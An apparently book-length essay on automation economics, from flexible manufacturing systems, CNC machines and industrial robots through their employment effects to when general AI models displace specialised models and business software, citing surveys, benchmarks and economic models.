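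Flexible manufacturing systems (FMSs) were hard to count because nobody agreed on what one was. An American manufacturers' association required at least four machines, with automatic handling and computer control. Probably almost no system in the world met the usual Soviet definition, which required it to make any part within its capabilities, in any quantity and at any time, for no more than the cost of mass production.

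A typical system had four machine tools and cost a few million dollars, although Fiat had spent about $300 million on a plant that automated 80% of engine assembly work. About a third of the systems could make no more than ten different products, and only about a fifth could make more than 100. Sheinin and Tchijov doubted the higher figures because firms claiming more than 50 products usually gave round numbers, which suggested that they were reporting what their systems might make in theory.

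The reported benefits were large. Flexible systems ran for 2.6 shifts a day, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for conventional metalworking equipment. They cut the number of workers by an average factor of 3.6, excluding two extreme cases. The average reported payback time was 2.75 years, but Sheinin and Tchijov were sure that only successful firms had reported one.

These systems spread slowly because they were expensive and had the scheduling and reliability problems described in the previous section. By the time Japanese manufacturers had largely solved the reliability problem, many buyers had also learned to demand less from a system.

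### Ten parts in America, 93 in Japan

In 1986 Jaikumar, a professor at Harvard Business School, published a comparison of American and Japanese systems that made similar products. In their 1988 paper *Manufacturing Innovation and American Industrial Competitiveness*, Cohen and Zysman used his figures as evidence that the United States was falling behind because of how its firms organised production.

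| Average per system | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 7 | 6 |
| Different parts made | 10 | 93 |
| Yearly volume of each part | 1,727 | 258 |
| Rate of introducing new products (United States = 1) | 1 | 22 |

The Japanese systems don't seem to have given up output for this variety. Multiplying the averages gives about 17,300 parts a year for an American system and 24,000 for a Japanese one, or roughly 2,500 and 4,000 per machine. The comparison is rough, because the product of two averages need not equal the average output, and some parts take longer to make than others. But if the American plants had accepted less variety in return for more volume, one would expect their systems to have made more parts than the Japanese ones.

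Jaikumar concluded that most American firms were using flexible machines to make a few products in large numbers, as if they were transfer lines. In many cases the new systems did worse than the conventional machines they had replaced. He argued that "it is the management that makes the difference," not the technology.

Cohen and Zysman tried to explain why American managers bought flexible machines and then used them rigidly. Mass production had worked so well for so long that American companies had built their labour relations, management training and reward systems around it, and a new machine did not change any of these. After spending $50 billion on production over several years, General Motors had the lowest profit margins and the highest break-even volume in the industry. Cohen and Zysman also distinguished between two kinds of flexibility. A firm has static flexibility if it can shift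 between its existing products when demand changes, and dynamic flexibility if it can keep improving its process and introduce new products quickly. A firm can buy much of the static kind from a machine-tool builder, but the dynamic kind depends on engineers and workers who understand the process well enough to keep changing it.

Other evidence suggested that organisation mattered. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Integrated Manufacturing* describes two international surveys of what made factories productive. In both, plants that had simplified production and shortened the time a product spent in the factory were more productive, but investment in advanced technology had no direct relationship with productivity. These are correlations, and well-run plants may have been better at everything. Still, they count against the idea that American factories mainly needed more advanced machines.

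### Whitney's disagreement with Jaikumar

Whitney draws almost the opposite lesson from the early systems, which he thinks were too complex and too flexible. By 2004 a typical FMS had only three to five machines, which did a few operations on a few kinds of part. He calls the FMS "a niche technology, not the savior of US manufacturing", effective for buyers with limited aims, and says this holds despite Jaikumar's paper.

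He also gives an example of a system that impressed people who didn't have to run it. In April 1976, Whitney and a colleague, Nevins, visited PRISMA, a large East German system that the chief marketer of an American toolmaker had praised highly. They saw stacks of finished parts at the output but almost no raw castings at the input, and porous, half-machined parts on the floor. When the general manager asked what they thought, Nevins said it was very impressive and asked whether they planned to make any more, and the manager answered "No!"

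The IIASA data partly support Whitney. Sheinin and Tchijov found that more flexible systems had longer payback times, probably because flexibility raised a system's price faster than the value of what it made. Tchijov and Alabian (1988), in *Flexible Manufacturing Systems (FMS)*, analysed a larger IIASA database of 400 to 480 systems. As the number of products a system could make rose towards 200, its productivity gain over conventional machines shrank to a factor of about 1.4. The gain rose again to about 3 for the few systems that made well over a thousand products. But up to about 200 products, systems that made more products also shortened delivery times by more, so a plant that needed to respond quickly to customers might reasonably accept the smaller productivity gain.

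Jaikumar and Whitney may disagree less than they seem to. Whitney visited Yamazaki Mazak's lights-out factory in 1991 and reports a joke made there that American customers wanted machines that held 120 tools, while Japanese companies were happy with 60. If that was typical, American firms bought more flexibility than Japanese firms did and used less of it. This would explain both Jaikumar's figures and Whitney's complaint that the machines were too flexible.

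Jaikumar's averages also cannot show how many different parts each plant should have made. A plant whose customers want the same ten parts every year gains nothing by making 93. Such a plant may have been wrong to buy an FMS, since dedicated or simpler machines would probably have made the ten parts for less.

### Small systems did as well as very expensive ones

Tchijov and Alabian also compared what the systems cost with what they achieved. One of their measures was the lead time, which runs from a customer's order to the delivery of the part. For systems that cost less than $4 million, the line that best fitted the data was

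factor by which lead time fell = 6.0 − 1.01 × cost in millions of dollars

and for the more expensive systems it was

factor by which lead time fell = −0.6 + 0.46 × cost in millions of dollars

By these formulas, a $1 million system cut lead time to about a fifth, and a $3 million system only to about a third. A buyer would have had to spend about $12 million to match the $1 million system. Set-up time, unfinished stock and the number of workers followed a similar pattern. Tchijov and Alabian concluded that systems costing around $1 million were the most effective and those costing $3 million to $4 million were the least effective.

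The line for the cheaper systems is statistically weak, and the sample contains only firms that published or supplied figures, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers. Perhaps a medium-sized system had most of the scheduling problems of a large one without enough work to pay for solving them, but Tchijov and Alabian don't test this. Their result does agree with what Whitney saw buyers choose later.

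### Who bought the systems, and what they got

Maly's *Strategic, Organizational, Economic and Social Issues of CIM* (computer-integrated manufacturing; 1990) reports on another IIASA survey, of 39 systems in Finland, Sweden, Austria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Bulgaria. Most of the buyers had more than 500 employees, and none had a weak position in its home market. Buyers in the market economies exported about two-thirds of their output on average. A system cost around $6 million, which probably kept small firms away.

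Each company rated the importance of the benefits it expected on a scale from 1 to 5, then rated the actual results in the second year. Companies in the market economies gave high ratings to 4.9 goals on average, above all to various forms of flexibility. Companies in the planned economies gave high ratings to only 2.5, and cared more about raising output. The Czechoslovak companies rated hardly any goals as important. According to Maly, this was because a government agency had decided on the investment, for reasons the company's managers often did not know.

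Most of the companies got roughly what they had expected. Three of the nine Finnish systems fell short of their main goals, and the lowest-scoring one belonged to a company that experts considered very successful. Maly suggests that a flexible manufacturing system was too small a part of a company to determine its overall success. The companies rated their own systems, and managers who have spent $6 million may be reluctant to call the result a disappointment.

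Machines made up only about 40% to 60% of the investment. The rest went on transport, storage, inspection, computers, planning and training. Operators trained for about three months in Sweden, at a cost of about $6,000 each, and for about six months in Austria, at about $10,000. Almost none of the systems employed unskilled workers, and they had about four times as many engineers per worker as conventional equipment. The operators were also young, and in the Austrian cases their average age fell from 42.5 to 29.

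In the market economies, about half of these systems were run by small, self-managing teams and about half had lost a layer of management, but these were often not the same systems. Many people had expected the systems to bring both changes, but the machines evidently did not require any particular way of organising the work.

The Swedish plants made far more improvements to their systems after installation than the Finnish and Austrian plants, and the operators initiated 60% of the major ones. Maly found no clear differences in pay or training that could explain this. He thinks the likely reason is that Swedish companies consulted their workers before and during installation and spread technical knowledge through the whole firm. The sample is small, but the finding fits Jaikumar's view that firms with similar machines could get very different results.

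### A forecast that failed

In 1987, *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology* surveyed 253 facilities in four regions. It found rapid exponential growth everywhere except in Eastern Europe, and concluded that "factory-of-the-future concepts will become widespread soon". In 2004, however, Whitney described flexible manufacturing systems as a niche technology.

The survey evidently used the same data as Darrow's *A Survey of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Implementations* (1986), a report for the US National Bureau of Standards. That report has the same total and the same four regions, with 107 systems in Western Europe, 64 in the United States, 59 in Japan and 23 in Eastern Europe. Darrow had no money for visits or telephone interviews, so he collected the systems from published articles, and he acknowledged the method's limits.

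Darrow's graphs showed the cumulative number of machine tools installed, which could not fall even if some owners had scrapped their systems or stopped using them. The dates were also unreliable. When an article did not say when a system had started work, Darrow often had to use the article's date, so a rise in publicity could look like a rise in installations. Sheinin and Tchijov had the same problem with dates. They and an earlier study each counted 115 systems up to 1984, but the average age of a system was 2.9 years in their data and 5.1 years in the earlier study.

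Even with perfect data, it would have been hard to tell in 1987 what kind of growth this was. Sheinin and Tchijov found that the number of new systems per year was growing along a straight line, by about four a year, and they expected even that to slow down. Suppose that there were 200 systems in 1985, of which 32 were new that year. The total had then grown by 19% in a year. This table continues the series in two ways, without subtracting any systems that owners scrapped:

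| | 1985 | 1988 | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total keeps growing by 19% a year | 200 | 337 | 1,140 | 6,490 |
| Each year brings four more new systems than the last | 200 | 320 | 740 | 1,680 |

After three years the two totals differ by only about 5%, far less than the uncertainty in the counts, but after twenty years one is almost four times the other. A forecaster who fits an exponential curve to a short series is therefore assuming the long-run result, not inferring it from the data.

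The early buyers were also unusual. Among the Japanese systems whose products Darrow could identify, 61% of the machines made parts for machine tools, so the companies that sold flexible automation were also among its main users. A toolmaker can use its own factory to test a system and show it to customers. In the United States, 27% of the machines made military products. Purchases by either group were little evidence of whether an ordinary manufacturer of pumps or gearboxes would want a system.

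Programmable machines became common, as the survey predicted, but most were not bought as part of an FMS, and factories without people remained rare. A manufacturer could buy one CNC machine, learn to use it, and buy another a year later. It could then group several machines into a small cell, with a person moving parts between them. Each step cost far less than a complete system, and a mistake in one step did not stop the whole plant. Some carmakers replaced their transfer lines with arrays of CNC machines.

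Forecasters could make the same mistake about AI if they count only the most ambitious installations. A company may have no department run entirely by agents even though most of its staff use a general model for part of their work.

### Five million robots

Industrial robots spread more slowly than CNC machines. A machine tool holds the workpiece in a known position, but a robot often has to handle parts that are slightly out of place. Many early robots, like the welding robot in Massachusetts, had no sensors to detect this, so the buyer also had to pay for fixtures that held every part in exactly the right position. Programming the robot and connecting it to the rest of the plant added to the cost.

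Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025.

| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | over 600,000 | +11% |
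| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

China accounted for 59% of the installations and nearly all of the growth. Installations in the rest of the world, calculated from the percentages, were about 246,000 in both 2024 and 2025. Sales moved in opposite directions in Germany and the United States, although the robots were presumably available on similar terms in both countries, so what robots cost and can do cannot alone explain the pattern. Investment by local industries clearly matters. In Brazil, car plants more than tripled their robot purchases in 2025, most likely because Chinese carmakers were building there.

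Unlike Darrow's totals, these figures allow for robots that go out of service. The number in use rose by about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 of the new robots, almost a third, only made up for old ones.

The International Federation of Robotics also puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66. Germany, in third place, has one for every 21. Even there, more than sixty years after the first robots, factories are still far from running without people.

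The federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 by 2029, growing about 7% a year from 2026. As an industry body, it has some interest in being optimistic, but it has a much longer record to draw on than the FMS forecasters had, and it predicts slower growth than in 2025. It expects better machine vision, sensing and AI to widen the range of jobs robots can do, and easier programming to reduce the cost of installing them. These improvements address the problems that held early robots back.

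### What happened inside the plants that adopted CNC

Economists have measured the effects of CNC by comparing plants and by comparing whole industries. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) compared plants in one industry, valve making. Because these plants make similar things with similar machines, the researchers could look at how long a machine took to do its work, as well as at sales and profits. According to Boustan and colleagues, plants that adopted CNC became more efficient, with shorter run times, and advertised for more skilled operators.

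Other plant studies from the 1990s had mixed results on skill. Keefe found that machine shops with CNC replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders. Doms, Dunne and Troske found that plants that added computer-assisted equipment did not hire more college graduates than other plants. These findings can all be true, because a shop may employ fewer machinists and more operators while each operator needs to know more than before.

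Comparisons between plants can be misleading about jobs because they can miss losses that one plant's automation causes at its rivals. Suppose one valve maker buys CNC machines, wins orders from its rivals and hires ten people, and the rivals then lay off fifteen. A comparison would show more jobs at the plant with the machines, although the industry had lost five. Most studies of firms that adopt robots find that those firms hire more people, with an exception in the Netherlands, but measuring the effect on all workers requires data from the whole industry.

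### Effects on whole industries

Boustan and colleagues did this for seven American metalworking industries from 1968 to 2007. The difficulty is that an industry might buy CNC machines because it is already growing, or because it is in trouble and needs to cut costs. They therefore did not use its actual purchases. They calculated how exposed each industry was to the technology:

exposure = sum over all tool types of (the tool's share of the industry's equipment in 1958 × the CNC share of world exports of that tool)

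For example, suppose lathes made up half of an industry's tools in 1958 and presses the other half. If 80% of the lathes and 10% of the presses that exporters sell are now computer-controlled, the industry's exposure is 45%. This measure depends fairly little on what American managers wanted, because the 1958 shares date from before computer-controlled tools spread, and the exports are those of Japan, Germany and Italy, whose toolmakers designed mainly for customers at home. It also matches actual adoption reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.74 in the years for which there are figures.

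The next table shows the changes associated with 10 percentage points more exposure, roughly the difference between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990.

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Yearly capital spending | +15% |
| Value added per worker | +9% |
| Labour's share of value added | −1.6 percentage points |
| Production workers | −11% |
| All employees | −6%, but possibly zero |
| Workers with a high-school education or less | −14% to −21% |
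| College graduates | +19% |

The gain in productivity and the loss of production jobs held up in every check that Boustan and colleagues tried. The fall in labour's share, however, disappears once they allow for imports or for changes in the workforce. The rise in college graduates disappears if they leave out precision mechanisms, the most exposed industry, and such dependence on one industry is a risk when there are only seven. The result for total employment has also changed. An earlier version, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, found that total employment rose, while the version accepted by a journal (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2025) emphasises higher productivity and fewer production jobs.

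Boustan and colleagues compared employment in 722 local labour markets between 1970 and 2000. Where exposure to CNC rose three points more than elsewhere, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell 3.2 points more. The average area lost 4.7 points, and the study attributes about two-thirds of that to CNC. That fraction is rough because it comes from comparing a difference between places with an average change over time.

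Employment in manufacturing as a whole, however, fell by only about 0.35 points with exposure. Metalworkers, or people who would otherwise have become metalworkers, found jobs in other kinds of manufacturing and in trade. They could do so because CNC stayed in metalworking for decades. If a technology enters many industries at once, as general AI models are doing, workers have fewer unaffected industries to move to.

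Job losses also depended on bargaining. In the early 1970s, about 45% of metalworkers belonged to unions. Ten points more exposure to CNC machines was associated with 15% fewer non-union jobs, but no clear change in union jobs. Boustan and colleagues suspect that unionized firms bought the machines and kept their workers, but cannot rule out that these firms bought the machines more slowly. When General Motors planned in 1984 to bring CNC machines into its plant in Linden, New Jersey, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees rather than opposing the machines.

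Some workers went back to school. About 5% of the men in the sample, none of whom had a bachelor's degree, were enrolled in higher education at any time. Ten points more exposure raised that share by 2.5 points. Most of the increase was in full-time, four-year degrees, a much bigger commitment than the three to six months of training that Maly found for FMS operators.

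## When general models displace narrow software

An employer who already has a program for a job can keep it, replace it with a general model, or have a general model write a better program. The choice depends largely on the kind of program. A specialised AI model, such as one that turns scanned invoices into text, interprets messy material, so a general model can replace it by doing this better or more cheaply. An ordinary business program, such as payroll or stock control, applies fixed rules and keeps records. It already gets the arithmetic right, so a more capable model offers much less improvement.

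Specialised models are easier to study, because researchers can put the same questions to both kinds of model and compare the answers.

### Two medical tests with opposite winners

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three general models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. The graders, 149 American physicians, compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them.

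OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities that the physicians rated. Its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points on accuracy and by 39 on the quality of its sources. On accuracy, Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points. But physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in only 38% of comparisons, and in the rest they saw no difference or preferred Claude. Brevity may also have lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy score, since its answer was the shorter one 83% of the time and every system scored better on accuracy when its answer was longer.

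A study published the same month by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found the opposite. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical reference tool. The researchers first used 500 questions from two public benchmarks, HealthBench and MedQA, and had three AI models judge the answers. After peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on the answers to these questions, the researchers added 100 real questions from doctors and had three physicians, from a pool of 12, grade each answer blind.

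Both studies have conflict-of-interest problems. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the NYU study, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its product to build a competing one. Oermann stands by the results and the disclosures. OpenEvidence collected the data for Feng and colleagues' study and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers works for the company. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the survey.

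Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, and they say the NYU questions came from an institution's own version of ChatGPT. Doctors probably ask the two tools different things. Adam Rodman, a physician Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won, by a smaller margin, when Feng and colleagues' physicians graded answers to HealthBench questions. It also isn't clear that the AI judges were to blame. When Feng and colleagues had general models grade the same answers, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own, but the AI judges still mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best. Neither study measured whether patients did better, and the developers have since replaced all of these general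 models with newer ones.

Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for doctors, and don't think their result shows that general models are incapable of this work. They gave the general models little help of that kind, but a hospital could presumably provide some of it.

### Legal research and document reading

The two kinds of tool were closer in law. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions about American law to three legal research tools and to ChatGPT, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored six points higher on citing relevant and valid sources, which Vals AI attributes to the tools' databases. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information, because it searched the open web. It was also the only participant whose scores didn't drop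 on questions about the law of more than one jurisdiction.

Vals AI collected these answers in July 2025, so they are a poor guide to how either kind of tool performs now. It also let vendors withdraw before publication, which may have kept weaker legal products out of the results.

The most detailed comparison is of document reading, which means turning an image of a page into text, tables and formulas that other software can use. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on 1,475 pages, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Each page came in a clean version, a version with simulated damage, and a version that somebody had photographed, photocopied or sent through social media. The table gives scores out of 100 for five models.

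| Model | Kind | Clean | Simulated damage | Photographed or shared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | general | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| TeleOCR | specialised | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | specialised | 79.6 | 78.0 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | specialised | 64.5 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 59.3 |

The specialised model TeleOCR scored highest on clean pages but fell behind when the pages were crumpled or badly lit. On average, general models lost about 9 points between clean and photographed pages, while specialised systems that first analyse the layout and then read each region lost about 14. The welding robot in Massachusetts had the same weakness with frames that were out of place.

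Vendors' own tests can give a very different impression. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) reports that the vendor's model beat every other model it was compared with, including Gemini 3 Pro, on an older benchmark, OmniDocBench. In the 58-model test, the same model scored below the average of 63.8. This newer test uses freshly generated pages, so models are less likely to have trained on them.

The older benchmark also barely separates the best models now. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 96.83 for Xiaomi's small model, 96.87 for TeleOCR and 96.58 for OvisOCR2, another specialised reader. TeleOCR and OvisOCR2 differ by 0.3 points on that benchmark, compared with 5.6 points on the clean pages of the newer one. An employer would learn more from testing the models on a few hundred of its own pages than from either benchmark.

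### Where narrow models still lead

Private data gives some narrow models an advantage. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters that sorted patients' requests at a hospital. Trained on the hospital's own records, it beat a general model with 7 billion parameters and a medical chatbot. The chatbot had far more medical knowledge, but the task was to apply the hospital's administrative categories, which can't be inferred from medical knowledge. The comparison favored the small model, though, because the larger models had no training on the hospital's data and were weak by 2026 standards. A leading model with the hospital's rules in its instructions would be much harder to beat.

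Specialized models can also be much cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports on MedGemma, a family of medical models based on Google's general model Gemma 3. Its 4-billion-parameter version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. MedGemma also beat much larger general models on medical image tasks and lost only a little of Gemma's general ability.

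Medical training seems to help models most when the answers are fixed in advance. In *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tests, the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2%. It outperformed nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but trailed the best of them on open-ended work, such as writing a management plan. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that, apart from the larger version of MedGemma, medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove medical training useless, because many of the general models were also newer or bigger.

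Faster narrow models are harder to displace when someone is waiting for the answer, as with the decision models that responded in about a quarter of a second. Certification can keep a narrow model in use even when a general model is better. A regulator approves medical software for a stated use, such as reading mammograms, so a hospital can't switch to a general model just because it scored higher on a test.

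A purpose-built tool without such advantages can perform much worse than a general model. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of arranging 24 calculations on an AI chip, scoring them by energy multiplied by delay, where lower is better. DOSA, a method designed for this problem, scored 80.2. An agent running on Gemma 4, an open general model with 31 billion parameters, scored 43.1, and a group of such agents with separate roles scored 39.3. The general model needed no private data, and software could score each arrangement.

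### Why general computer chips beat special ones for decades

These tests compare tools at one moment, but an employer who buys a specialised tool keeps using it while general ones improve. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) models this choice for computer chips. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel to design chips for a calculator. Intel instead built a general processor that software could turn into a calculator, and in 1971 it became the first commercial microprocessor. For decades, few companies found a specialised chip worth designing, because the next generation of general chips would soon catch up.

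Household motors went from general-purpose to special-purpose. Early in the twentieth century, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor that could drive several appliances for $11.50, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Thompson and Spanuth argue that universal motors died out because powerful motors stayed expensive. Manufacturers ended up matching the motor to the appliance, with a tiny one in a hand-held fan and one 350 times as powerful in a blender.

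In their model, a special chip has constant performance P_s. General chips start at P_u and improve by a fraction λ each year. For the price of one special chip, a buyer could instead buy a series of ever-better general chips lasting T years. The special chip is the better purchase if

P_s / P_u ≥ ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T ln(1 + λ))

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over the T years, as a multiple of their performance at the start. T depends on how many special chips the designer can sell:

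T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κN))

Here m is the number of years a buyer keeps each general chip (4), F is the fixed cost of developing the special chip ($30 million), κ is the cost of making one more chip of either kind ($50), and N is the number of special chips made. If N is small, each special chip's share of F is large. For the cost of one special chip, a buyer could then keep buying general chips for many years, which gives them time to catch up.

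For a million special chips, T is 2 × (1 + 0.6), or 3.2 years. If general chips improve by 48% a year, their average performance over that time is about twice what it was at the start, so the special chip has to be at least twice as fast. Thompson and Spanuth calculated the break-even volumes for two periods:

| Special chip's initial speed advantage | General chips improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | General chips improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
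|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

Special chips therefore became worthwhile at much lower volumes when general chips improved more slowly. Google, for example, designed its own chip for neural networks when it expected voice search to double its need for data centres.

The table's results for the smallest volumes are hard to believe. At 15,000 chips, T is 82 years, and nobody will run the same chip that long. The model's predicted direction of change is more convincing than its exact thresholds.

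Thompson and Spanuth also include the cost of rewriting software for a new chip, which they estimate at $11 a line. For a program of 100,000 lines, this adds about $1 million to F and raises the break-even volume by less than 4%. For Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, it adds about $500 million and raises the break-even volume nearly eighteen-fold. The cost of rewriting also makes it harder to return to general chips later. Now that general AI models write much of the code, switching in either direction should be cheaper.

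### A narrow model that lost its lead in months

The same reasoning applies to document reading. MinerU2.5, a specialised reader released in September 2025, scored 74.9 on the clean pages of the 58-model test. General models caught up quickly:

| General model | Released | Score on clean pages | MinerU2.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | October 2025 | 72.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | February 2026 | 76.1 | −1.2 |
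| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 83.0 | −8.1 |

Suppose a company had paid $53,000 for a reader of this quality, the price of the narrow model in the earlier example, and never updated it. Suppose also that each point on the test saves a clerk from redoing 1% of the pages, which was worth $8,300 per million pages in that example. This is only an assumption, because the test measures how closely the output matches the page, not how many pages are completely right. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out running costs.

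At a million pages a year, a lead of 2.5 points is worth about $20,400 a year. If general models had not improved, the reader would have paid for itself in 2.6 years. But its lead lasted only four months, from October to February, so the company would have saved about $6,800 and lost most of the money it spent on the reader.

At 10 million pages a year, the company would have saved about $68,000 over the same four months. It could have recovered its $53,000 before February and then switched to the general model. The break-even point is about 7.8 million pages a year. So a narrow tool can be a good purchase even if a general one is certain to overtake it, provided there is enough work for the savings to cover its cost first.

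Specialised models improve too. TeleOCR, released in August 2026, put them back in the lead on clean pages, four points ahead of the best general model. A vendor with many customers can afford to keep retraining its model, while a company that commissioned a model for itself often can't. Specialised document readers may therefore survive as a type of product even if most individual models are obsolete within a year.

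### The case for specialisation, and the case against

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialised systems should in principle outperform general ones. With limited computing power, they argue, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better than one that covers many. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem. They also compare AI systems with living things and firms, which tend to do well by fitting one niche closely.

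Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even humans are specialists. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, yet it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

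The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it covers all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern, whereas the tasks employers pay for have a great deal in common. Reading an insurance claim and reading a contract both require language, arithmetic and some knowledge of human behavior, so training on one can help with the other. The argument from limited computing is better, but it compares systems with the same budget. A general model's developer can spend far more than a narrow model's developer, because customers in every industry share the cost.

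Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend something less narrow than their title suggests. They want AI that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any important task. A factory machine that its owner could reset for new tasks like that would count as general-purpose.

Belova and colleagues, who proposed "societies" of small models to save energy, also give a reason for them based on data. They think that general models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where formal rules give their reasoning a structure. In medicine or law, someone would first have to build that structure. They also point out that much of the best data is in companies' private files, which developers of general models can't collect from the web.

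The hospital's triage model and the legal databases fit this argument well. But a general model can also search a private database. If the hospital or the legal publisher allows this, the narrow model loses the advantage it had from private data, though the data's owner still benefits from controlling access to it.

The case for absorption is mostly empirical. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher quoted by Spichak, says that general models often outperform "smaller bespoke models" once they are large enough to take in data from specialist fields. The results from the HIV study and the photographed pages support this, but those from the clean pages and the medical images do not. A narrow model seems safest where the work is high-volume and changes little, or where it depends on data or approvals that competitors can't get. A general model will probably overtake a narrow one whose main advantage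 is slightly better accuracy today.

### General models that write narrow programs

A general model can also displace one narrow program by writing another. Suppose a company has to calculate late-payment charges on a million invoices a year. If it runs a general model on every invoice at one cent each, it pays $10,000 a year. It could instead have the model write a program, and pay an engineer for a day to test it. If that costs $700 altogether and the program costs almost nothing to run, the program is cheaper above

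$700 / $0.01 = 70,000 invoices

The program's errors are also easier to find and fix. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would get about 1,000 charges wrong each year, perhaps with no pattern to help find them. If the program mishandles leap years, it makes the same mistake on every affected invoice. That could be expensive, but once someone notices, the engineer can correct the rule and rerun all the invoices. Unless someone changes the program, it will also treat the same invoice the same way next year, whatever the model's vendor does.

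A program like this can't handle a letter from a customer whose goods arrived broken. The company could have the general model read such letters and leave the calculations to the program. If 3% of invoices lead to a letter, the model's yearly cost falls from $10,000 to $300. The model has then displaced some of the clerk's work and created a new piece of narrow software, much as general machine tools made parts for transfer lines.

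Qi and colleagues had AI agents repeatedly rewrite a program that sends data across a distributed computer system, to reduce the cost of the transfers. With their best version, the transfers cost 657 on the test's scale, against 930 with a program that another AI coding method had produced. The resulting program is also cheap, and it can run without the agents once they have finished.

One worry is that nobody will understand or check all these programs. Tests help, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A formal proof can cover every input within stated limits, and another program can check each step. Such proofs used to take too much expert work for ordinary software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

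A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. A proof that a payroll program never crashes doesn't show that it deducts the right tax. Proving that requires someone to turn the tax rules into exact statements, which may take more expertise than writing the program. Even so, a company can check a fixed program once and then run it a million times, whereas a general model that handles every case itself has no fixed set of rules to check.

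### Payroll, accounts and other business software

Cheaper programming threatens the companies that sell business software. A customer who pays for a large package and uses a tenth of it could have a model write that tenth. Vendors also often charge per user, so they could lose revenue if agents do most of the work. A customer with 500 users at $100 a month might then need only 200, cutting its yearly bill from $600,000 to $240,000. Employees could also end up doing everything through an agent. The program behind it would then be little more than a database, and much easier to replace.

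But writing the code is only part of the cost of such a program. A payroll system holds years of records that have to be exact. It controls who may see or change a salary, and it keeps an audit trail, a log of who changed what and when. An agent built on a general model still needs somewhere to store the salaries it updates, and the company using it has even more reason to want permissions and a log than when only people made the changes. A company that writes its own system also has to move the old records, keep up with changes in tax law, and answer for mistakes that it could previously have blamed on a vendor.

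These arguments give stronger reasons to expect the functions of business software to survive than to expect its current sellers to. Businesses will still need records, permissions and logs, but a cheaper competitor could provide them, or a customer could build them with a model's help. Large employers with their own engineers seem most likely to build their own. A small firm that pays a few hundred dollars a month for payroll software would save very little by doing so and take on a lot of risk.

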